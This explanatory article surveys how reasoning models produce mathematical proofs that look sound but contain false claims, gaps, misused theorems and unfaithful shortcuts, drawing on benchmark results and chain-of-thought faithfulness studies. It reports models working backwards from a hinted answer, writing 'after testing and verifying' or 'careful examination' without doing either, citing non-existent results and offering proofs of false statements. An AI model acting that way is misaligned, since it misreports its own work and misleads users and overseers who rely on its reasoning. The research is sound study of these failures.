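# Detecting subtle errors and unfaithful shortcuts in long mathematical reasoning

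## What are an error, a gap and an unfaithful shortcut in a mathematical argument?

A reasoning model is a language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) trained to write out intermediate work before it gives an answer. This work can fill many pages for a mathematical problem. Even when it reads like a careful argument, it can rest on a false claim, skip a justification the argument needs, or give a reason that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers study how often these faults occur and how reliably people and programs find them.

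The *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before or together with its final answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares the trace to what a tutor might say while helping someone study. A trace can contain false starts, and a mistake in it does no harm if the model openly fixes it a few lines later. The *written proof* is the finished argument the model presents to readers. It may differ from the trace as much as a mathematician's paper differs from the notebook behind it.

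Checkers divide both kinds of text into *steps*. A step is a unit that a checker judges separately, usually a claim with its justification. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, which came to 1,860 steps, or about nine per solution. A step passed only if it was both correct and sufficiently supported, and a step that built on an earlier mistake also failed. So if step three of ten is wrong and every later step depends on it, these graders record eight bad steps where others might record one.

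### A right answer from a wrong step

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct because 16 × 4 = 64, but the step is invalid. Cancelling works on a factor that multiplies the whole numerator and the whole denominator, whereas these 6s are digits that stand for 6 in the numerator and 60 in the denominator. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

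*Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the trick as a mathematically inaccurate method that happens to reduce the fraction correctly. If the numerator has the digits *a* and *b*, and the denominator has the digits *b* and *c*, cancelling *b* gives the correct value only when (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*) = *a*/*c*, which simplifies to *c*(9*a* + *b*) = 10*ab*. Apart from fractions equal to 1, only four fractions with digits from 1 to 9 satisfy this equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. People do cancel digits this way in practice. Doron Zeilberger's foreword to Ekhad (2017), *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, retells a story by Haim Shapira, who once used the trick on 16/64 while teaching probability to engineering students.

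A grader who looks only at the final answer gives this solution full marks. Many mathematics tests for AI work this way because a program can easily compare an answer with a known one. Pandit and colleagues object that a correct answer is necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution.

Correct answers with faulty working can be very common. *Faith and Fate* (2023) examined how transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, and found at least one error in the working for 82.3% of the correct final answers. The models are old and the task is narrow, so this figure is little evidence about current systems. Checking the final answer is even less useful in a proof problem, since the problem usually states the conclusion and the grader can mark only the argument.

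### Valid is one thing, faithful another

Now suppose that a model recalled that 16/64 is 1/4, or divided top and bottom by 16, and then gave cancelling the sixes as its reason. This is a *post-hoc rationalization*, a justification for an answer that came from somewhere else. A model that really did get the answer by cancelling the sixes has made an honest mistake. The two outputs could be identical, in which case a reader can't tell from the text which of these happened.

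An argument is *valid* if every step follows from earlier steps, the stated assumptions, or an established result whose conditions hold. A competent reader can check this from the text alone. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, and judging it requires evidence from outside the text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

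Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on the internal computation of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiments provide examples of three of the four possible combinations. The fourth example, the honest mistake with 12/24, is invented.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model reasoned by way of the square root of 64. The researchers found that same intermediate step in its internal activity. | Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1. Internally, one path had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. |
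| **Invalid** | A model strikes out the twos in 12/24, writes that it did so, and answers 1/4. | Given a hard cosine to compute and a hint about the result, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. |

The carried 1 is the odd case because nothing in the explanation is wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) states that an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by a different line of reasoning. Faithfulness matters to a reader who treats the trace as evidence about the model, for instance to guess whether it will get the next problem right. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore it, because a valid proof proves the theorem however the model arrived at it.

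An *unfaithful shortcut* is a clearly illogical step that a model uses to reach an answer and presents as if it were sound. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) add two conditions when they search for such steps. The model must never acknowledge the jump in its trace, and it must classify the step as illogical when shown it in a separate conversation. The second condition excludes steps that the model simply didn't know were illogical. They also discard every solution with a wrong final answer, to concentrate on unfaithful rather than mistaken reasoning. This filter makes sense because a broken step seldom leads to the right answer by itself, so when the answer is right, something else has probably produced it. They find unfaithful shortcuts less often in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

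The example of 16/64 is probably meant to show that an invalid method can give the right answer by luck, since striking out the 6s leaves 1/4. Changing the numbers helps test whether a model used that method. A model that strikes out the shared digit will answer 1/4 for 12/24. If it answers 1/2, it has another method available, and its stated reason for 16/64 becomes suspect, though it might use different methods on different fractions. Arcuschin and colleagues measure *behavioural* faithfulness, which they treat as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. They consider a trace often more useful for discounting a bad output than for certifying a good one.

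### Other ways for an argument to fail

A *false claim* is the simplest fault. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, give the example of concluding from *a* < *b* and *c* < *d* that *a* − *c* < *b* − *d*. Put in 1 < 2 and 3 < 7, and the conclusion reads −2 < −5. (Their table mentions only negative *c* and *d* as the trouble, but positive numbers break the rule just as easily.)

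A *gap* is a place where a needed justification is missing, whether or not the claim is true. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model tried to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. Its argument was that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, and so must be a circle, but it never showed that a shortest curve exists. The theorem is true, but the omission matters because the same pattern of argument "proves" that 1 is the largest whole number: any whole number *n* above 1 is smaller than *n*², so only 1 can be the largest.

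The expert who reviewed that proof marked the missing existence argument as a *fatal* error, meaning that it breaks the whole chain of reasoning. The expert marked an earlier mix-up of two sign conventions as *recoverable*, meaning that a local correction would repair it.

Human authors leave gaps too, often on purpose. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) reports the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps. An author may work through a step but omit it because the intended audience doesn't need it, or may never have verified the step. Mathematicians tolerate a fair amount of both. An *inferential* gap, where the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind, is always a mistake. Peter Scholze diagnosed one in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

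Which flaws count against a proof is partly a matter of taste, and studies set different standards. Under the grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), checkers flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. They let obvious slips of notation pass. Kong and colleagues count a proof as fully correct only if the experts found no errors, even recoverable ones such as slips of notation. The same proof can therefore pass in one study and fail in the other, so comparing their error rates calls for caution.

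A *misused theorem* is a genuine result applied where its conditions fail, or where the author has not shown that they hold. Guo and colleagues give the example of differentiating a function known only to be continuous; the absolute value of *x* is continuous at 0 but has no derivative there. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) audited eight attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash at research questions. They confirmed no invented citations, but in every attempt the model relied on at least one important claim without justifying it. In one, it applied a genuine integral formula outside the setting the formula covers. In another, it introduced a false statement as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it, so that statement is both a false claim and a gap. The sample is small and comes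 from one mid-range model, but it shows why checking the references is not enough.

A *missing case* can remain in a proof for a very long time. Proposition 35 in Book III of Euclid's *Elements* states that when two chords cross inside a circle, the product of the lengths of the two pieces is the same for both chords. Euclid proves it when both chords pass through the centre and when neither does. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that he omits the case where exactly one does. The proposition also holds in that case. The paper marks 17 gaps in Book III and concedes that what counts as a gap is subjective.

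A *circular argument* uses its conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. "16/64 is 1/4 because 16 is a quarter of 64" is an obvious example. Circularity is harder to spot when the premise restates the conclusion in different words. Kong and colleagues describe a model that assumed a relation was a partial order (a kind of ranking) while proving that it had the properties that define one.

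In a *silent correction*, a later step repairs an earlier mistake without comment. A trace might state that 16 × 4 = 68 and on the next line reduce 16/64 to 1/4, as though the product had been 64. *Faith and Fate* calls a correct value from an incorrect computation a "restoration error". The mathematical error is minor because it is easy to fix. But the later step evidently did not use the earlier result, which is a reason to doubt that the trace records the actual computation.

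### Measuring how well a checker does

A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean, in which a program checks every inference. The program checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it can accept a proof of a *misformalization*, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended theorem.

Proofs in ordinary language need another kind of judge. A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether a step or a whole proof is correct. One type, the *process reward model*, learns in training to score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Suppose a verifier goes through 100 proofs, with these invented results:

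| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct proofs** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **Flawed proofs** | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The eight flawed proofs that the verifier accepts are *false acceptances*, 40% of the flawed proofs. The four correct proofs that it rejects are *false alarms*, 5% of the correct ones. *Precision* is the share of rejected proofs that are flawed, here 12 out of 16, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of flawed proofs that the verifier rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%.

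The plain accuracy of 88% overstates how well the verifier in the table detects errors, because a program that accepted everything would still score 80%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on correct items (here 95%) and the accuracy on flawed items (60%), which is 77.5% for this verifier and 50% for the program that accepts everything. Pandit and colleagues and Kong and colleagues also report a *balanced F1* score, the harmonic mean of the same two numbers. It is lower than balanced accuracy when the two numbers differ, at 73.5% for this verifier and zero for the program that accepts everything.

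The term "false positive" can mislead readers because its meaning varies between papers. Kong and colleagues use it for a false acceptance, because a valid proof is their positive case. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee looked for flaws, so their positives are flagged flaws. Their tool searches for phrases like "standard argument" and asks a model whether the claim beside the phrase lacks support. All five of its confirmed flags were real, a precision of 100%, but they fell in only four of the eight flawed proofs, a recall of 50%. It missed the misused integral formula, which had no such phrase beside it.

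A user who relies on a verifier mostly wants to know how likely it is that an accepted proof is wrong. That depends on the verifier and on what share of the proofs it checks are flawed. In the table, 8 of the 84 accepted proofs are wrong, about 10%. If the same verifier checked 100 harder proofs, 80 of them flawed, and accepted flawed and correct proofs at the same rates as before, it would accept 32 flawed proofs and 19 correct ones, so nearly two thirds of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

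## How often do reasoning models write proofs that look right but are wrong?

On competition problems, the share of flawed proofs fell from nearly all to almost none in about a year, at least for the strongest models. In early 2025 the leading reasoning models matched top human competitors on the AIME, an American school contest in which every answer is a whole number. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) gave several of these models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs, and had experts mark the whole argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about 25% of the marks. The best model released before the contest earned just under 5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

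### Olympiad proofs in 2026

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for the 2026 USAMO from MathArena, an evaluation platform run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia. Each model tried the six problems four times, producing 24 proofs worth a total of 168 points. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, or 165 points, so it lost marks on at most three proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that a contest this small can't reliably rank models, but the gap of about 50 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is hard to attribute to chance.

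Three language models first marked each proof against a rubric, and the lowest mark counted because model judges tend to be generous. People then reviewed every solution. Many proofs for the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, and for those the reviewers assumed that the three models had together found every fault. An algebra slip that all three missed would not have lowered the mark. The choice of judge also affects scores considerably. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the only judge, Opus 4.6 would have scored 66.1%.

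*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, that official graders marked at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and a single point on each of Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had both put the total at about 32, and the whole excess came from Problems 3 and 6. The team let the search continue after the deadline, and it eventually produced a better proof for Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 out of 7.

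*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) grades the same six problems more strictly. A proof earned seven points if the argument was complete and zero if any step it depended on was unproved. A second model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The models that the report classes as below the frontier failed to solve Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. The software around a model also made a large difference. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, the report's own agent framework.

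### Marking the process as well as the answer

In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 150 problems to try to measure the flawed reasoning that answer-only marking misses. For each problem, a person listed the assertions that any correct solution needs, usually about five. A judge model then checked each step of a solution against this list and marked it valid or invalid. The process score is the share of valid steps, scaled to ten, minus penalties for making the first error early and for having many more or fewer steps than the list. A combined score weights the process at 70% and the answer at 30%. A solution with the right answer but only half its steps valid would get 6.5 before penalties, compared with 10 on an answer-only test.

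The best model scored 5.8 out of ten on answers alone. Combined scores averaged 4.36, and the highest was 5.14. The paper's abstract compares the 5.8 with the 4.36, which sets the best model against the average one. The gap between the two best scores is about two thirds of a point, and part of it may reflect length rather than error. The judge's marks also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.64). These figures suggest that answer-only marking overstates how well models perform, but they are a poor guide to how many right answers depend on a faulty step.

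### Textbook proofs

Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, tested five models on 63 problems from graph theory, the study of points and the links between them. The problems come from university course material and fall into three groups: basic definitions, exercises that trace an algorithm by hand, and graduate-level proofs. Three mathematicians with experience of grading graduate courses marked every proof in the last group without knowing which model had written it. These are the scores when the researchers simply posed the question:

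| Model | Definitions (31 problems) | Algorithms (21) | Graduate proofs (11), human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.8% | 57.1% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.0% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76.7% | 28.6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 38.1% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 23.8% | 0% |

Newer models have since replaced all five, and with only 11 proofs, each problem is worth about nine percentage points. The graders sometimes disagreed about what counts as a complete proof. Their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

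GPT-5 did better on graduate proofs than on the more elementary task of tracing algorithms. In eight of its nine failures on the algorithm exercises, it chose the right method but made a mistake in carrying it out. Asking again gives little protection against such mistakes. The researchers repeated each failed algorithm exercise three times with the model that had failed it, and in 50 of 71 cases the model was wrong all three times.

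Longer proofs were harder to grade. The graders reported trouble finding the core argument in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs, which averaged 3,976 words, compared with 243 for GPT-5's.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with far more proofs. Models had to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, each from the definitions, the basic assumptions and the earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and an AI judge flagged 29 of its 1,395 proofs. Two co-authors with mathematical training reviewed the 29 and confirmed errors in 26, or 1.9% of all 1,395. In the other three, the judge had objected to a missing case about cube numbers, although the propositions concerned only squares. The judge flagged none of the 465 proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 or the 465 by GPT-6 Astra.

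The same model, Opus 4.6, lost more than half the marks on the 2026 USAMO, so the difficulty of the problems clearly matters a great deal. The 1.9% is also a lower bound, because the judge had instructions to presume a proof valid and to flag only a few kinds of defect that it could document. It passed 64 of the Opus proofs without reading the argument closely, because they cited exactly the same results as Euclid's. The human reviewers read a random 18 of the 371 passed proofs that took a different route from Euclid's and found no errors, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 15% in that group. The count of zero for the two newer models rests on the AI judge alone.

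The confirmed errors cluster in the harder propositions. Euclid's own proofs of those propositions average 755 words in English translation, compared with 314 for the whole work. The errors were less persistent than those in GTBench, since no proposition failed in all three runs. The model repaired all 26 faulty proofs when given a description of the error.

The study is mainly about style. Definitions and basic assumptions account for about 40% of the citations in Opus 4.6's proofs but only 13% in the human proofs. The model tends to rebuild an argument from the foundations where Euclid would cite a later, more powerful proposition. Instructing GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions hardly changed this habit. The habit makes extra work for a checker, because Opus 4.6 made roughly 3,575 citations per run, nearly twice the 1,889 in the human text, and each one is a place where the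 cited result might not support the claim.

### Research questions

A research question has no textbook proof to fall back on. First Proof is a benchmark of unpublished questions from mathematicians' own work, and the leading models failed on nearly all of the ten in its first batch. (On the second batch the best model got six or seven of ten basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.) The mathematicians who set the first questions wrote accounts of what went wrong, from which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee drew up four types of failure:

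- **Fabricated citation.** On a question in algebraic topology, several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist.
- **Smuggled premise.** The model asserts a substantial claim as background knowledge, with neither proof nor citation.
- **Silent reformulation.** The model solves an easier problem. One question asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out trivial constructions. The model used a standard recipe that builds the process out of the distribution itself, which is what the question had excluded.
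- **Local-to-global gap.** Each local step works, but nothing shows that the steps fit together. A model smoothed a surface correctly near each corner and never checked that these repairs agreed where they overlapped.

The unjustified claims in their audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model since replaced, were all smuggled premises. One of the eight proofs concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions from quantum field theory. The problem was to determine whether adding the same smooth, non-zero function to every field produces a distribution *equivalent* to the original, meaning that the two assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no, but the model answered yes. The first two lines below are close to its own words, and the last two show how its conclusion follows from them.

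1. *The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field measure.* The Gaussian free field is a simpler distribution that mathematicians understand well. This line is false in three dimensions. The corresponding statement in two dimensions is true, on a bounded region, which may be why it sounds familiar.
2. *"This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory."* There is no such result. The line names no theorem and no paper, so a reader has nothing to look up.
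3. *Shifting the Gaussian free field by a smooth function gives an equivalent measure.* This is true, by a standard result called the Cameron–Martin theorem.
4. *The shifted Φ⁴₃ measure is therefore equivalent to the original.* The shifted Φ⁴₃ measure would be equivalent to the shifted Gaussian one by line 1, that to the unshifted Gaussian one by line 3, and that to the original by line 1 again. The logic is sound, and the conclusion is false.

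The other two attempts at this question reached the same wrong answer from different premises. One expanded a shifted expression as though it were ordinary algebra, but in this setting the shift changes the correction terms. That attempt contains no phrase such as "fundamental result" that would make a reader suspicious.

### The commonest faults

GTBench gives the clearest ranking. For its 11 graduate proofs, Nader and colleagues list the types of fault that the human graders recorded, with all five models taken together. Counting the problems on which each type appears gives this order:

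| Fault | Problems affected, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Right method, wrong execution | 10 |
| Argument stops before its conclusion | 8 |
| Wrong method | 7 |
| Invented or misstated theorem | 2 |
| Refusal to answer | 0 |

The last row helps explain why these failed proofs look correct. The five models wrote 55 proofs in total, most of them wrong, and no model ever declined to answer.

The ranking may not carry over to harder mathematics. Smuggled premises were the most common error in the Gemini 2.5 Flash audit, whereas the stronger models in First Proof fabricated citations. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or from the three questions they chose. In geometry, each step of a proof can seem sound even though the points and lines cannot all lie where the proof puts them. A separate check for such contradictory diagrams produced 11 of the 29 flags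 in the Euclid study.

### Asked to prove something false

Every proof of a false statement is flawed, so a grader only has to check whether the model offers a proof. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) uses this to test ten models on 504 false statements. To create the statements, a language model altered problems from 2025 competitions, and an IMO medallist refined the results and discarded weak ones. For example, one original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

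GPT-5 gave false proofs for 29.0% of the false statements, the lowest rate of the ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%. Newer models have since replaced both. On the 321 proof-style problems, GPT-5's rate was higher, at 38.9%. Its rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. So a user is more likely to get a false proof on problems the model can't solve, and often the user can't check those proofs either.

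MathArena runs a similar test on research mathematics called BrokenArXiv. Its 87 statements contradict results in the abstracts of papers from early 2026, and the prompt simply asks the model to try to prove them. A model earns full credit for calling the statement false or admitting that it has no proof. It earns half credit for quietly changing the statement into something provable, and nothing for a proof of the false statement. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives these scores alongside those for final answers and for the 2026 USAMO:

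| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. Given how the scoring works, Opus 4.6 must have offered a proof of the false statement, or of a barely altered version, at least 90% of the time. A model that writes proofs well may still try to prove false statements. GPT-5.4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on the USAMO but scored about half as much on this test.

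Some of these failures happen because models go along with the request for a proof. In a variant with 56 of the statements, the researchers showed models both the true and the false version and asked whether each was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected 60.7% of the false ones, although it had scored only 13.8% on the same statements when asked to prove them. Other failures happen because models can't tell that the statement is false. GLM 5.1 rejected 49.1% of the false versions, while random guessing would reject half.

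The researchers also let models criticise and revise their own proofs for up to two rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, while GLM 5.1's barely changed, from 12.1% to 12.5%. The researchers read the revisions and found that the models mostly tried to repair the flawed proof and seldom questioned the statement.

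## Do models hide shortcuts or argue backwards from an answer?

When a user asks for a proof of a false statement, the conclusion comes from the user. A model can also choose a conclusion itself and then write an argument to fit it. If that conclusion is true, neither an answer key nor a test with false statements will reveal that the argument was written backwards. Researchers have found both hidden shortcuts and backwards arguments in model-written reasoning, but the confirmed cases make up a small share of solutions, and some could be ordinary mistakes that happened to lead to a correct answer.

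### The search for shortcuts

Arcuschin and colleagues searched for unfaithful shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. They kept 215 of 326 problems, all with answers that are hard to guess. They dropped yes-or-no questions, for instance, because a model can get those right without solving the problem.

Six models attempted the problems, a reasoning model and an ordinary model from each of three developers: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Alibaba's QwQ 32B and Qwen 72B. Newer models have since replaced all six. The search had four stages:

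1. A judge model compared each final answer with the reference answer, and the researchers discarded the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A judge model picked out the *critical* steps, meaning those on the stated path to the answer. This removed dead ends and steps that only recheck earlier work.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. Between them, the questions cover whether the mathematics is correct, whether the step supports the final answer and whether it takes a shortcut. One asks whether the step makes "an obviously invalid deduction". A step remained a candidate only if all eight answers fitted the pattern of a shortcut.
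4. One of the researchers read every solution that contained a candidate.

The search infers unfaithfulness when a model reaches the right answer through a clearly invalid step. This inference depends on correctly judging that the step can't lead to the answer, and one of the study's examples shows how hard that is.

### A sum that should not have worked

A Putnam problem from 2015 asks for the sum of 2^*a*/(3^*b* · 5^*c*) over all whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that are the side lengths of a triangle. The correct answer is 17/21. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, started by summing over all triples of positive whole numbers, whether or not they form a triangle. That sum splits into a product of three simpler ones:

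(2 + 4 + 8 + …) × (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …) × (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …)

The second and third factors are 1/2 and 1/4. For the first factor, the model used the standard formula for a geometric series, the first term divided by one minus the ratio, and wrote 2/(1 − 2) = −2. That formula holds only when the ratio is between −1 and 1, but here the ratio is 2, so the sum grows without limit. The product of the three factors would be −1/4, which is impossible for a sum of positive numbers, yet the model gave 17/21 as its final answer.

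It is tempting to conclude that the answer came from somewhere else. But the invalid method gives exactly the right answer to anyone who carries it through. The next task is to subtract the triples that do not form a triangle, in which one side is at least as long as the other two together. The same formula assigns these values to them:

| Triples to subtract | Value from the formula |
|---|---|
| *a* at least *b* + *c* | −4/3 |
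| *b* at least *a* + *c* | 3/14 |
| *c* at least *a* + *b* | 5/84 |

The result is −1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21. The impossible values cancel because, for fixed *b* and *c*, the formula gives −2 for the whole series 2 + 4 + 8 + … and −2^(*b*+*c*) for the part that starts at 2^(*b*+*c*). The difference, 2^(*b*+*c*) − 2, is the true sum of the finitely many terms before 2^(*b*+*c*). So the model may well have reached 17/21 by the route it wrote down. The step would then be invalid but faithful, as when someone uses the digit trick on 16/64 and reports doing so.

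Another example from the study is much harder to explain as an honest mistake. The task, from a 1963 problem, was to find the whole number *a* for which *x*² − *x* + *a* divides *x*¹³ + *x* + 90. The answer is 2. Qwen 72B tried *a* = 2 and stated that the two roots of the quadratic are roots of unity, which are numbers that give 1 when raised to some whole-number power. It then wrote "After testing and verifying" and gave the answer, although it had not tested anything in the text.

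The claim about the roots is false, since their product is 2 and every root of unity has absolute value 1. It also contradicts the answer, because if *x* had absolute value 1, then *x*¹³ + *x* would have absolute value at most 2 and could not cancel the 90. Something else must therefore have produced *a* = 2. The model may have recalled the answer, since the problem was more than sixty years old. It may also have guessed, because substituting *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 shows that *a* must divide both 90 and 92, which leaves only 1, 2, −1 and −2.

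### How often shortcuts occur

The table gives the number of correct solutions in which the human reviewer confirmed at least one shortcut. The last column shows what a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged in a repeat of the search.

| Model | Correct solutions | Confirmed shortcut | Flagged by the newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 (4.4%) | 22.8% |
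| DeepSeek V3 | 79 | 3 (3.8%) | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 (1.2%) | 9.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 51 | 10 (19.6%) | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 105 | 1 (1.0%) | 16.5% |

(The paper gives slightly different totals in different places. With its other total for Qwen 72B, 41 correct solutions, the rate would be 24%.)

The three reasoning models had confirmed shortcuts in 8 of 391 correct solutions (2%), compared with 26 of 199 (13%) for the three ordinary models. The reasoning model had a lower rate in all three pairs, with both judges. The reasoning models also solved many more of the problems, so they may have used fewer shortcuts because they needed them less, not necessarily because they report their work more honestly.

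The absolute rates are much less certain than the ranking. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but shortcuts are so rare that disagreement on the remaining 1.7% is enough to change the rates several times over. Human review removed the first judge's false alarms, so the confirmed rates depend heavily on one researcher's reading. Arcuschin and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the sample for each model is small, but a small sample can make a rate too high as easily as too low.

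They also tried to show that these steps weren't just mistakes the model had failed to notice, by asking each model to judge its own steps in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 17 of its 21 confirmed steps clearly illogical, compared with 88 of its other 1,240 steps, or 7%. DeepSeek V3 recognised none of its four, and Qwen 72B only 3 of its 14. Most of Qwen's cases therefore fail the study's own condition that the model can recognise the step as illogical, and they look more like incompetence. Even for Claude, the test doesn't show that the model recognised the flaw while writing, because it may have noticed it only on review.

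In a further experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made two more attempts at each of the 13 problems on which it had a confirmed shortcut. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, so the behaviour recurs on these problems and is not a random slip. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut. The main search kept only right answers, so it would have missed the other 12 solutions with shortcuts. One would expect these results from a model that covers a guess with confident prose when it can't solve a problem, or from one that reasons badly and is sometimes lucky. The study does not settle which of the two happened.

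### Silent corrections and remembered answers

Memorization could explain some of these cases. A model that saw a problem and its answer during training can write a wrong line and still reach the right answer, because the answer didn't depend on that line.

The researchers first came across this explanation while looking for silent corrections. They gave five ordinary models many easier problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the steps in several passes. On school-level word problems, at most 0.12% of any model's correct solutions contained a silent correction. On high-school competition problems, the share ranged from 0.44% for DeepSeek V3 to 2.07% for Llama 3.3 70B. On university and school exam questions in mathematics and physics, it ranged from 0.22% to 2.14%, with the same models lowest and highest.

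Some of the corrections are trivial. In one word problem, a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket *y* and wrote *y* = 2 × *y*, which holds only if *y* is zero. Two steps later it wrote *y* = 2 × 70 = 140 and then reached the correct total. A human grader would probably read the first equation as a notation mistake.

Arcuschin and colleagues present these figures as a negative result. They found no silent corrections that they could confidently distinguish from cases where the model had probably seen the problem before. In their most striking example, an experimental Gemini model "deduced" that the answer to a Putnam problem was 28, although the number appeared nowhere in its earlier working and the previous step contradicted it. Other checks showed that models remember parts of old Putnam problems. Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied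 the side lengths of a rectangle, 11 and 5, when given only the opening words of a problem from 1997. The researchers suspect that writing out pages of related work makes a model more likely to recall an answer, but they have no evidence for this.

To test whether memory explains the shortcuts too, they repeated the search on the 2024 Putnam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The judge flagged 17 candidate shortcuts and the human reviewer confirmed 14, so memory of the answers can't be the whole explanation.

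One of the 2024 problems is to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1. For *n* = 2 it tried a single set of values, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The conclusion is true, but the trace contains no such examination.

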